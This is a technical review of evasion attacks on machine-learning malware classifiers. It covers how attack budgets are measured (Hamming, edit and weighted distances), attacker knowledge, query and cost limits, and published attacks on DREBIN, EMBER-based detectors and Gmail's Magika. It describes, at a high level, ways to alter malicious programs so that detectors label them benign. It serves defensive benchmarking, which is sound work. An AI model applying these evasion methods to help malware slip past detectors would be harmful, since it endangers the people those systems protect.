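# Testing malware classifiers against evasion attacks: attack budgets, attack strength and benchmarks for defences

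## What a malware classifier sees and what an evasion attack changes

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that labels programs as malicious or benign. It is trained on a large collection of labelled programs and then used on programs outside that collection. An evasion attack changes a malicious program at test time (after training has ended) so that the classifier labels it benign. The change must be functionality-preserving, meaning that the program still carries out its malicious behaviour.

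Older antivirus products rely mainly on signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malware. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) points out that these rules usually miss new malware, even when it has the same functionality as known malware. A classifier can generalise to files that no analyst has examined, but it can also make errors that an attacker can search for, so a robustness test has to search for them first.

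### Judging a file without running it

Static detection classifies a file from its contents alone. Dynamic detection runs the program in a controlled environment and records what it does. Raff and colleagues list the drawbacks of the dynamic approach: it needs an instrumented virtual machine, some malware detects the test environment and does nothing malicious there, and the environment may differ from the computers that the malware targets. Static detection avoids these problems and can stop a file before it runs. It cannot classify every possible program correctly, because the general problem is undecidable, and it cannot examine code that a program downloads or decrypts only once it is running.

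A static classifier therefore works from a file's appearance, which an attacker can change without changing what the file does. Most evasion attacks on static classifiers rely on this.

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with an old DOS header, kept for compatibility, followed by headers containing the information Windows needs to load the program. A section table then gives the locations of the sections, which hold the compiled code, initial data and resources such as icons. Any bytes after the last section are called the overlay, which the Windows loader ignores.

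*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) published a set of engineered features for such files, meaning measurements that experts chose in advance. Five of the eight feature groups come from parsing the file: general properties, header fields, imported functions, exported functions and section properties. The other three need no parsing. They are counts of each byte value, a histogram relating byte values to local randomness, and statistics about readable strings. Because the number of function and library names is not fixed, the extraction code assigns each name to one of a fixed number of slots (1,024 for imported functions), and two names may share a slot. The 2018 version produced 2,351 numbers per file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version, which produces 2,568 and adds features for digital signatures and parsing errors, among others.

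Anderson and Roth trained gradient-boosted decision trees on these numbers. Each tree applies a short series of tests to feature values, and each new tree is trained to correct errors left by the earlier ones. The score is the sum of the outputs of all the trees (100 in their model).

An Android application is a zipped package. Its manifest file declares the application's components, the permissions it requests and the hardware it uses, and the file classes.dex holds the compiled code. The detector DREBIN, by Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), extracts strings from both files and turns each into a feature that is 1 if the string is present and 0 if it is absent. Four of its eight feature sets come from the manifest (hardware, requested permissions, components, and the events that components respond to) and four from the code (restricted calls, permissions actually used, suspicious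 calls, and network addresses). A linear classifier adds up the learned weights of the features present.

The other main type of detector reads raw bytes instead of engineered features. MalConv, a neural network by Raff and colleagues, takes about two million bytes as input. It pads shorter files and cuts longer ones, so anything beyond the limit has no effect on the verdict. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, but the numbers are only labels, so byte 77 is no closer in meaning to byte 78 than to byte 200. MalConv therefore starts with an embedding, a learned table that replaces each byte value with eight numbers. Next, 128 filters scan the file in windows of 500 bytes, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response from anywhere in the file. The final layers turn these responses into a probability that the file is malware. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes how later raw-byte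 detectors have moved from convolutional networks like MalConv towards transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

Designers don't have to choose features for a classifier that reads raw bytes, but engineered features are still useful. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors trained on the same Windows files, scoring them on accuracy, ageing, robustness and speed. Boosted trees on EMBER features came first overall.

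### From a score to a verdict

Each of these models outputs a score, and a file is classified as malware if its score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of benign files classified as malware. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also produces more false positives. In Anderson and Roth's experiment, the boosted trees detected about 93% of malware at a threshold of 0.871, which kept the false positive rate below 0.1%. A lower threshold, with a false positive rate just under 1%, detected over 98.2%. MalConv, trained on the same files, detected 92.2% and 97.3% at those two rates.

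A detection rate is almost meaningless without a false positive rate. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) cites an Android detector that missed only 0.1% of malware but flagged 17.9% of benign applications. The false positive rate matters even more in an evasion test, because the attacker succeeds by pushing the score below the detection threshold, and a lower threshold makes that harder. A detector can therefore look robust just because it raises more false alarms, so a fair comparison first sets every detector to the same false positive rate, measured on benign files.

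Ponte and colleagues set detection thresholds to give a 1% false-positive rate, a common choice. They exempt only detectors with robustness certificates, because a new threshold might interfere with the fixed voting rule on which the certificates' guarantees depend. A 1% rate is high for practical use, since a system that scans 100,000 benign files would raise 1,000 false alarms. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. Meeting that limit requires a higher threshold, so the same malware needs a smaller drop in score to evade detection.

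### Program files and feature vectors

An attacker changes program files, but the classifier works on numbers computed from them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines terms to distinguish the two. The problem space Z is the set of real objects, here program files, and the feature space X is the set of number vectors computed from them. A feature map φ converts each file z into a feature vector x = φ(z), and the classifier g returns the label g(φ(z)).

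An attack in feature space looks for a change δ such that g(x + δ) is "benign". An attack in problem space looks for a transformation T of the file such that g(φ(T(z))) is "benign" and T(z) still works. The feature-space attack is much easier to compute, since for many models the attacker can use calculus to find which numbers to change. But the attacker then needs a file that has the new vector, and φ generally has no inverse. Many files can share one vector, because features such as byte counts discard the order of the bytes, and some vectors belong to no working file. Changing a file to alter one feature can also alter others. Adding an imported function to a Windows program changes the import features, but it may also change the file size and the byte counts. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features.

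With a raw-byte detector, the feature map does little more than copy the file, so it is trivial to find a file that matches a given byte sequence but hard to make sure that the altered file runs. For either kind of detector, an evasion rate measured on vectors alone may include attacks that no working program could carry out. Park and Yener (2020) make the same distinction in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, noting that an evasive executable poses an immediate threat but an evasive feature vector does not.

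### A worked example with six features

This example uses a linear classifier in the style of DREBIN, with only six yes/no features and invented weights. The score is f(x) = w·x + b, the sum of the weights of the features present plus a constant b = −1.5. The classifier labels an app as malware if its score is 0 or more.

| Feature | Weight | Malicious app | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | +2.0 | 1 | 1 |
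| Reads the device identifier | +1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains a suspicious network address | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declares a settings screen | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a home-screen widget | −1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Declares use of the camera | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score f(x)** | | **2.0** | **−0.5** |

The original application scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, so the classifier labels it malware. Adding the settings screen lowers the score to 0.5, which is still malware. Adding the widget as well lowers it to −0.5, and the classifier labels the application benign. Both additions are harmless, and the malicious part of the application is unchanged. No other pair of additions would work, because even the settings screen and the camera together only lower the score to 0, which isn't low enough.

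The attack only adds features because removing them can break the application. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* that adding a manifest entry generally doesn't affect existing functions, whereas removing a permission takes away something the application needs, and carelessly removing code can stop it from running.

In this example, lowering the threshold to −1 stops the attack, even with all three harmless features added. But a legitimate messaging application with the text-message permission and a settings screen scores −1.0, so the classifier would now wrongly flag it as malware.

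### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In the example, the attacker can read the table of weights and pick the two most negative entries. In a black-box attack, the attacker gets only the model's answers. If the model returns its score, trying each of the three harmless features once reveals all three weights. If it returns only "malware" or "benign", the attacker has to try combinations of features. The example has only seven combinations, two of which work, but a real feature space has far too many to try them all.

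In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains a stand-in model, optimises the attack against it, and then submits the result to the real target. The attack works to the extent that the two models agree. If the stand-in wrongly ranked the camera above the widget, the attacker would choose the pair that scores 0, and the target would still detect the application. Testers also use transfer attacks for convenience. Ponte and colleagues found that direct attacks on the certifiable detectors required too much computation, so they tested those detectors with files optimised against other models.

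The term "grey-box" often covers everything between full knowledge of the detector and none, and Park and Yener warn that it means little until the tester spells out what the attacker has. Demontis and colleagues define separate levels. Their weakest attackers know nothing about the detector. At the next level, attackers know the feature set and have collected their own sample of applications. Above that, they also know the learning algorithm and can train a stand-in for the detector, and at the top level they know the trained weights too. Demontis and colleagues concede that real attackers are unlikely to reach the top level, but include it because it bounds the damage that less informed attackers can do, provided that the tester finds the best attack available at that level.

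### Why the picture from image recognition misleads

Much of the theory of evasion comes from research on image classifiers, where the attacker alters pixels so that a model mistakes one object for another. The change has to be small enough that a person would not notice it. Pixels suit this purpose because any value between 0 and 255 gives a valid image, and a slightly different value gives a slightly different shade.

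Bytes have the same range but neither of those properties. Changing one byte of code may make a program crash, while adding a megabyte of data to a part of the file that the program never uses may not change what it does. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the program will still work. There can be other reasons to keep changes small. Demontis and colleagues, for example, limit the number of changes partly because heavy manipulation leaves traces that a defender could find. But a limit on changes to software needs its own justification, because the one based on human eyesight does not apply.

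Grosse and colleagues made one of the early attempts to apply evasion methods from image classifiers to malware classifiers. They trained neural networks on the DREBIN data, which contain 129,013 Android applications, 5,560 of them malicious, described by 545,333 yes/no features. Their white-box attack computed which absent feature would most increase the network's "benign" output, added it, and repeated this until the network classified the application as benign or the attack had added 20 features. To keep the application working, the attack could add only manifest features. Twenty features is a considerable addition, since the average application in the data has 48.

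Across all the networks, 35% to 84% of the malware detected before the attack evaded detection after it. With some outlying cases excluded, the range was about 60% to 80%. These rates do not rank the networks fairly, because their false positive rates differed, from 0.3% to 6.9%. The three networks that were hardest to evade all flagged more than 5% of benign applications, so some of their apparent robustness may have come from flagging more applications in general. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the easiest network to evade also flagged about 5% of benign applications.

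Later work has superseded this setting. Its applications date from August 2010 to October 2012, according to *Android HIV* (2018). Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could remove the added manifest entries before classification, for instance by detecting permissions that the code never uses. They also argue that a cap on changed features is a poor guide to what an attacker can do to a real application. Their attack transplanted working code between real applications, using a collection of about 170,000 from 2017 and 2018. It evaded both DREBIN and a version that Demontis and colleagues had hardened against evasion.

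## Choosing the unit in which the attacker's changes are counted

Grosse and colleagues stopped their attack once it had added 20 features. Such a limit, called an attack budget, consists of a number and a unit. They could instead have limited the number of lines added to the manifest, the growth in file size, or the number of bytes that differ from the original. Each choice would allow some attacks and rule out others, so a budget of 20 means little unless the tester states the unit.

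The tester chooses a distance d and a limit ε. An attacked sample x′ made from an original x is within budget if d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Ponte and colleagues include this condition in their definition of the detection rate at a budget. Their formula works for any attack method, so several attacks can be compared on one scale, but only because they all use the same d.

### Counting features

The Hamming distance between two vectors of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ:

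d(x, x′) = number of positions i where xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

For yes/no features, the Hamming distance is the number of features flipped. The attacker in the six-feature example added a settings screen and a widget, so the Hamming distance is 2.

Counting flipped features is easy and fits detectors like DREBIN, but it counts them all equally. Declaring a widget and removing the permission to send text messages are one flip each, although only the second would break the malware. A tester can deal with this by counting additions and removals separately, or by allowing only additions. A harder problem is that the unit measures changes to the feature vector, and one change to the program may flip one feature or fifty.

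Engineered features for Windows files are mostly numbers, so the size of each change matters as well. If δ = x′ − x is the vector of changes, the usual measure is an lₚ norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 the norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and as p grows it approaches the largest single change. But a norm combines quantities that have no common scale. If file size in bytes and the number of sections are both features, one extra section counts as much as one extra byte. Dividing each feature by its spread in the data removes most of this problem, but the norm still treats the features as independent, even though a file that gains a section normally gains bytes too.

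### Giving features different weights

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, use a weighted budget instead:

‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here Ω is a matrix of weights. In the simplest case, each feature has one weight, and the feature can change by at most ε divided by that weight. A feature with a weight of 10 can change at most a tenth as much as a feature with a weight of 1.

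They tried several ways of setting Ω. One used the correlation between each feature and the malware label, and another used Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's output. A third was a mask that allowed changes only in features an expert would expect the attacker to alter. The last used the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where the matrix Σ describes how features vary together in real files. This distance is smaller for changes that follow the usual pattern than for changes that go against it. Making a file bigger and adding a section would count as a smaller change than making it bigger while leaving its sections the same.

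With correlations and Shapley values, the most informative features get the lowest weights and so the most room to change. This suits adversarial training, which Erdemir and colleagues had in mind. Adversarial training trains a classifier on attacked samples as well as ordinary ones, and the training should include the changes that would harm the classifier's performance most. But these weights don't measure how difficult each change is for an attacker, so a tester who wants to measure that has to set the weights from knowledge of the file format.

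To test whether weighting helps, Erdemir and colleagues trained neural networks with uniform and weighted budgets, matched the average size of the changes, and tested the networks on real altered files. On Windows programs with EMBER features, every weighted budget gave better detection than the uniform one. The mask had an advantage because it covered exactly the three feature groups that the test attacks changed. Of the other weighted budgets, the one using the Mahalanobis distance computed from benign files came closest to the mask in detection at all but one of the budget sizes tested.

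They also tested a classifier for malicious PDF documents. With ordinary training, it detected 11.1% of the attacked files. Adversarial training with a uniform budget raised this to 87.4%, and a weighted budget raised it to 92.9%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered files. Most of the gain therefore came from adversarial training itself, and the choice of unit added 5.5 percentage points.

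### Counting bytes

For a raw-byte detector, the simplest unit is the number of bytes replaced, which is the Hamming distance applied to bytes. It suits attacks that overwrite bytes in place. It is undefined when the attacker changes the length of the file, and it can overstate a small change even when the length stays the same. For example, moving the first letter of ABCDEF to the end gives BCDEFA, which differs from the original in all six positions.

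Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, argue for edit distance because of such misalignments. They start with a set O of allowed operations, chosen from deleting, inserting and substituting a single element. The edit distance is then

dist_O(x, x′) = smallest number of operations from O that turn x into x′

An edit distance that counts insertions, deletions and substitutions is called the Levenshtein distance. The Levenshtein distance from ABCDEF to BCDEFA is 2 (delete the A, then insert it at the end). If only substitutions are allowed, the edit distance is the Hamming distance. If only insertions and deletions are allowed, replacing a byte counts as two operations instead of one. Researchers who report an edit distance should therefore say which operations they count. Ponte and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance because their attacks both insert and replace bytes.

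Huang and colleagues count edits to whole machine instructions as well as to bytes, so that changing one instruction is one edit however many bytes it occupies. Counting instructions is closer to how an attacker would rewrite code, but it requires a disassembler to split the bytes into instructions, and a disassembler's output is not always reliable.

Edit distance can also be slow to compute. The standard algorithm compares every position in one file with every position in the other, which takes about ten trillion steps for two files of 3 MB. A tester can instead count the edits as the attack makes them. The total is an upper bound on the distance, since a later edit may undo an earlier one.

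Growth in file size is much easier to measure:

growth = (length of x′ − length of x) / length of x

Measuring changes as percentage growth in file size is useful if the concern is that bloated files attract attention or are awkward to deliver. But an attack that only overwrites bytes counts as zero growth, however many it changes. The percentage also depends heavily on the original file's size, since 4,096 extra bytes are 0.13% of a 3 MB file but 41% of a 10 kB one.

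Finally, a tester can count the pieces that the attacker adds, such as new sections in a Windows program or fragments of code in an Android application. This suits attacks that add whole pieces, because the count rises with the number of steps in the attack. But it ignores the size of each piece, so a ten-byte section and a ten-megabyte section both count as one.

### One insertion in every unit

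In a hypothetical example, an attacker inserts a new section of 4,096 zero bytes into a 3 MB (3,145,728-byte) Windows program, starting 1,024 bytes into the file. For simplicity, the example ignores the few header bytes that would also have to change.

| Unit | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Sections inserted | 1 |
| Edit distance (Levenshtein) | 4,096 |
| Growth in file size | 0.13% |
| Bytes replaced | Undefined; about 3.1 million if the files are compared position by position |
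| Yes/no features flipped | 1, if the only affected feature is "has more than five sections" |
| Numeric features changed | Up to 256 among the byte shares alone |
| Weighted distance (invented weights) | At most 0.76 |

The edit distance is exactly 4,096, because the new file is 4,096 bytes longer and each operation can add at most one byte. But the insertion moves all 3,144,704 later bytes to new positions. If the bytes were random, about 255 in 256 of those positions would now hold a different value. Real files contain long runs of identical bytes, so fewer positions would differ, but counting replaced bytes would still make this small insertion look like a rewrite of most of the file.

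Measures based on the classifier's features conflict in a similar way. Suppose the classifier records the share of the file taken up by each of the 256 byte values. Because the file is now longer, nearly all of these shares change, but none changes by more than 0.13 percentage points. The attack therefore looks very large if we count the features that changed, and very small if we measure how much each one changed.

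For the weighted distance, suppose the tester assigns a weight of 0.5 to each added section, 2 to each percentage point of change in the share of zero bytes, and 10 to each imported function removed. With p = 1, the distance is the sum of the weighted changes, so adding one section and changing the share of zero bytes by at most 0.13 percentage points gives a distance of at most 0.5 + 2 × 0.13 = 0.76. Removing a single imported function would add 10.

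None of these units shows where the new bytes are, which can determine whether they have any effect. MalConv reads only about the first two million bytes of a file. If a file already fills that limit, inserting 4,096 bytes near the start puts them within the limit and pushes 4,096 old bytes beyond it. Adding the same bytes at the end gives the same edit distance and growth, but MalConv never reads them. A test of a raw-byte detector should therefore state the position of the changes as well as their number.

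### When no program matches the vector

Better weights do not help when a vector within the budget matches no working program. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that a real attack has to meet:

- Available transformations: what the attacker is able to do to a file, for example add code but not remove it.
- Preserved semantics: which behaviour must stay the same. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so a set of tests has to stand in for one.
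- Plausibility: whether the altered file would look genuine to a person who inspected it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: whether the change would survive cleaning steps before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

None of the four is a distance, although a tester may use a distance to approximate plausibility. Together they determine which changes are possible in feature space. If the attacker wants to change the vector by δ, the altered program T(z) will usually have the vector

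φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for the side-effect features, here the changes needed to keep the program valid. The attacker did not choose η to lower the score, so it may help the attack or harm it.

In the six-feature example, adding the settings screen and the widget lowered the score from 2.0 to −0.5. Suppose the only settings-screen code available to the attacker contains a suspicious network address, to which the classifier assigns a weight of +1.0. The same two additions now give a score of 0.5, and declaring the camera as well lowers it only to 0, which still counts as malware. The evasive vector exists at a Hamming distance of 2, but this attacker cannot produce a program that has it.

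Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about this gap. The first is that an evasive program can exist only if an evasive vector exists within the feature-space constraints that follow from the four constraints above. This is because any successful change to a program also changes its vector, and that change is itself a successful feature-space attack. The second is that if an evasive vector exists, and the attacker can reach every permitted vector through a valid transformation, then the attacker can build an evasive program. Attackers can come close to reaching every permitted vector with images, because they can change each pixel independently, but they generally cannot do so with programs.

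A failed attack in feature space can therefore be good evidence of robustness if the search was exhaustive and its constraints were no tighter than the real ones. A cap on the number of changed features breaks the second condition. If the cap is 20 and one piece of inserted code flips 50 features, the cap excludes an attack that is possible in practice.

### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN and its hardened version by transplanting code from benign applications into malware. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of both detectors. The hardened version limits the size of each weight so that an attacker has to change more features to evade it. Each piece of code was transplanted with everything it needed to be valid. The inserted code never ran, so the malware's original behaviour stayed the same. Before using a piece, the researchers estimated its side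 effects by adding it to a nearly empty application.

Before the attack, the linear classifier detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious applications in the test set, and the hardened classifier detected 4,108. The attack was tested only on detected samples. In one setting it stopped as soon as the score crossed the threshold, and in the other it continued until the score was well inside the benign range.

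All the applications that the attack produced without software errors evaded detection, on both detectors and in both settings. That 100% needs some care, because the code-insertion tool failed on a sizeable share of the applications:

| Detector and setting | Applications processed without tool errors |
|---|---|
| Linear, just across the threshold | 89.5% |
| Linear, well inside the benign range | 85.0% |
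| Hardened, just across the threshold | 80.4% |
| Hardened, well inside the benign range | 73.3% |

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in the research software and exclude those applications from the success rate. If every error counted as a failed attack, the success rates would be the percentages in the table. The errors were more common where the attack had to add more, so excluding them favours the attack most against the hardened detector. Reporting both rates would be better. The check on behaviour only required each altered application to install and start on an emulator, which would not reveal a fault that appeared later.

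Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting features, as Hamming distance does, overestimates the robustness of the hardened detector. That detector forced the attack to add more features, but the altered applications were much the same for both detectors in other statistics, and most stayed within the range of benign applications. One piece of code can carry many features, so adding twice as many does not necessarily take twice as much work.

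This conclusion seems right, but the experiment does not measure how much extra work the hardening causes, because the attack had a 100% success rate with no overall cap on inserted code. The attack restricted only permissions, allowing each inserted piece at most one new permission and none that Android classes as dangerous. To measure the extra work, a tester would have to plot the detection rate against the number of pieces inserted.

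### Does the size of a change matter?

Some researchers object to distance budgets for malware in any unit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort attackers by what they are free to submit. Some must submit an input that a person cannot distinguish from the original, but a malware author can submit any program that delivers the malicious payload. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that such an attacker would start from a randomly chosen malicious file, let alone stay close to it in the defender's feature space. Malware that encrypts its payload and varies its own code already changes far more than a small budget would allow.

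Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, take a similar view but propose a different kind of limit. The attacker can use only transformations from a specified set M, but can apply them any number of times. A detector is robust if no sequence of these transformations can turn a program it detects into one it labels benign.

This approach accounts for some changes being harder to make than others. For example, existing tools can add sections automatically, while removing an imported function requires the source code, which someone who rents malware from its developer may not have. The approach also exposes weaknesses that tests with a small budget miss. In the example above, 4,096 bytes could change a byte share by only 0.13 percentage points, but an attacker with no size limit could keep adding bytes until the share of any chosen value was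 close to zero. Gimenez and colleagues call such histogram features fragile for this reason.

If the unit is a set of transformations M, the result is a yes or no, so it cannot rank two detectors that both fail. The result also depends on how complete M is, because a transformation the tester overlooked may defeat a detector that passed.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) give the best defence of byte counts in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, though they accept most of the objection. They agree that human judgement gives no reason to keep changes to malware small. A file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does harm, and changing 100 bytes is not inherently more obvious than changing 10. An attacker can rewrite an entire comment in a web page without altering what the reader sees.

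Nasr and colleagues nevertheless report success by the number of bytes changed. Evasion generally becomes easier as the attacker changes a larger fraction of the file, so the count roughly indicates how hard evasion is. It also lets them compare defences. In their work on Gmail's file-type model, changing 13 bytes succeeded in 90% of cases before they added a defence, while changing 50 bytes succeeded in 20% afterwards. An undefended model would eventually fail every time if the attacker could keep changing bytes, so a success rate without a budget could not have shown how easily it failed.

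Huang and colleagues argue for edit distance on the grounds that many attacks repeat small, local edits. For these attacks, the distance grows roughly in line with the number of repetitions, so it is a reasonable measure of the attacker's effort. This does not hold for an attack that inserts a megabyte of data in one step. They also point out that small edits matter for the tools that companies use now. When they ran a set of detection rules for YARA, a widely used scanning tool, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. They infer that an attacker could evade most of the rules with fewer than 128 edits, although a real attacker would also have to keep the program working.

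The objection is convincing if a budget is meant to describe what attackers will do. Nothing stops an attacker from changing 129 bytes when a defence works up to 128. But small budgets are still useful for measurement. If a detector fails after a 13-byte change, it will also fail against attackers who can change more. If it survives, the tester has learned only about 13-byte changes of the kind tested. Gilmer and colleagues allow that an imperfect classifier can be worth having if it relies on features that are hard to alter, and a tester using a suitable unit can measure whether a defence forces attackers to make harder changes.

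A comparison between defences needs the same unit and the same permitted changes, since overwriting 1,000 bytes of unused data is much easier than rewriting 1,000 bytes of code. The table gives a suitable unit for each common type of test and the other information a reader needs to interpret it.

| Detector and attack | Main unit | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no features; attack on vectors | Features flipped | Additions and removals separately; whether matching programs exist |
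| Yes/no features; attack inserts code | Code fragments inserted | Features flipped, including side effects; tool failures |
| Numeric features; attack on vectors | Weighted distance | The weights and where they come from |
| Numeric features; attack on files | Edit distance or sections inserted | Growth in file size; which feature groups changed |
| Raw bytes; attack overwrites in place | Bytes replaced | Which parts of the file the attack may overwrite |
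| Raw bytes; attack inserts or deletes | Edit distance | Operations counted; position of the changes; growth in file size |
| Raw bytes; attack rewrites code | Instructions edited | The disassembler used; edit distance in bytes |
| Several detector types on the same altered files | Edit distance | The manipulations allowed, identical for every detector |
| Any detector; no limit on the size of changes | None; a list of allowed transformations | What the list leaves out |

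## Setting a budget that a real attacker could have

A limit on how many bytes or features an attacker can change does not limit the work of finding out which changes to make. To find a five-byte change that works, an attacker may need a copy of the model, hundreds of trial submissions or a large collection of files, and getting any of these may be harder than changing one more byte. A test therefore also needs limits on queries to the detector, computing time, money, knowledge of the model, and data for training the substitute models used in transfer attacks.

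An attacker can partly replace one resource with another. An attacker with a copy of the detector doesn't need to query the original, and one without a copy may be able to train a substitute, given enough data and computing time. A tester who limits queries but doesn't say whether the attacker can train a substitute has not fully specified the budget.

### Queries to the detector

Each query gives the attacker either a score or only a label. A hard-label attack uses only labels.

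The number of queries an attacker can make depends mostly on where the detector runs. An attacker can install ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine, and test as many files against it as they like. A detector on a company's own servers is much harder to query. In slides about attacking real systems, Carlini (2021) writes that malware detection offers "almost no query-only access" and that the attacker also doesn't know the features or the model.

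*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the obstacles attackers face in Facebook's spam-detection system. The system has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, which stops attacks that send many queries in a short time. The others check how an account obtained its permissions, how it behaves and what it posts. Blocked attackers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same input may get different responses on different attempts. If an account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook can lower its rate limit.

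Queries also give the defender samples to study. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial phishing detector that sends pages it classifies with low confidence to human analysts. The company uses the analysts' results to improve the detector. An attacker who gradually pushes a page's score across the threshold is likely to produce many of these borderline cases.

Public scanning services carry a similar risk. Ponte and colleagues obtained almost 750,000 programs for their benchmark through VirusTotal, which scans uploaded files with many antivirus products. Files that an attacker uploads there for testing could end up in a defender's training data in the same way. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a significant advantage when the attacker moves first, because the defender can train a new model on the attacker's samples. Limiting an attack to 500 queries does not account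 for this advantage.

The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 contest, teams altered ten phishing web pages to evade seven detectors, which returned a probability for each page submitted. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Submission records obtained by Apruzzese and colleagues show that the winners, a team of two, used the fewest queries but finished on day 42, the last day of the contest. The third-placed entrant, working alone, had finished by day 12. The fourth team's queries were automated and probably took little human effort. Calendar time isn't an exact measure either, because the winners waited to see how the other teams did.

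The winners needed fewer than five queries for each combination of page and detector, so a few hundred queries can be plenty for someone with the right expertise. The figure may not carry over to malware. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) notes that web pages are easier to modify than malicious programs.

### Computing time, money and labour

Limits on computing time often reflect the tester's resources rather than an attacker's. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a Windows malware detector designed for monthly updates. One of their attacks was MalGuise, an existing method that alters program files with access only to the detector's score. It ran 40 search steps at each of six levels, up to 240 steps per file. They judged that a much larger search would be impractical for a real attacker because the running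 time was already considerable.

Their timings do not really support that. The longest run took 17.66 hours on 30 parallel workers, but it attacked programs from the older part of the training data, which contained about 3,060 malicious programs, at three detection thresholds. If the run included all of those programs, it used about ten minutes of one worker's time per program across the three thresholds. The true figure may be higher, because the attack handled only 32-bit programs and so may have covered fewer of them. Even so, an attacker who needs just one evasive file could search for much longer.

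A better reason to stop is that more computing no longer helps. Nasr and colleagues attacked Gmail's file-type model and varied how many candidate changes the attack tried at each step. They found diminishing returns at about 8,192 candidates. They ran these trials on their own copy of the model, so they sent no queries to Gmail.

Few researchers state costs in money, but *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) does. Its attack produced a new phishing address in 23 milliseconds, and registering the address cost a median of $11.99 a year, which would hardly deter anyone. On average, the attack evaded the detectors 66% of the time for addresses that imitated famous brands and 85% for those that imitated less popular brands.

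In work presented in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort. This is a serious omission if Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, is right. They quote him as saying that the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that can produce varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not the optimisation.

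If most of the cost of an attack is in developing it, the first evasive file is expensive and later ones add little. A cost per file is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states how many files share the development cost. Similarly, when an attack uses a language model, the cost of running the model is easy to report but leaves out the work of building the system around it.

### Knowledge of the model, and data to imitate it

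Levels of attacker knowledge usually cover only what the attacker knows about the model, but Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the attacker has to get past a whole system, of which the model is only one component. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also observe, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models are part of larger pipelines.

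Apruzzese and colleagues call a system open if its source code is public and closed if it is not. Some closed systems are also "invisible", meaning that the people they act on get little or no direct feedback. To get feedback from the commercial phishing detector, an attacker would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the phishing page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. This detector and a system that instantly returns a score both count as black-box, but making 500 queries would be far harder against the detector.

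An attacker who cannot query the detector can train a substitute, but needs data similar to the detector's training data. Nasr and colleagues collected 20 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub for this purpose. They also trained hundreds or thousands of substitutes in some experiments, so their strongest transfer attacks represent a well-resourced attacker.

### The attack on Gmail's file-type model

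Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail uses a series of checks. It starts with a fast signature scan, then uses file-type detectors, including a neural network called Magika, to choose a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another file type, Gmail may send it to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs. An attacker can therefore benefit from fooling Magika without directly fooling any malware scanner.

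Nasr and colleagues could attack Magika with full knowledge of the model because Google had published it. When they sent test files through Gmail, the results were consistent with the public version, and the production model turned out to have the same parameters. The white-box assumption was realistic because anyone could have downloaded the model.

The researchers used 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika recognised at the time. They chose the files by type, not by whether they were malicious, so an attack succeeded if Magika gave the wrong file type. The first experiment ignored whether the altered files would still open. Magika misclassified over half of the files after fewer than three byte changes, 90% after five, and nearly all after ten.

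The second experiment covered seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and two Office formats, and allowed only changes that left the file valid and working. The attack eventually succeeded on every type, and a limit of 13 bytes was enough for a 90% success rate. The limit was 5 bytes in the first experiment, but that experiment covered all 113 types, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of preserving the format.

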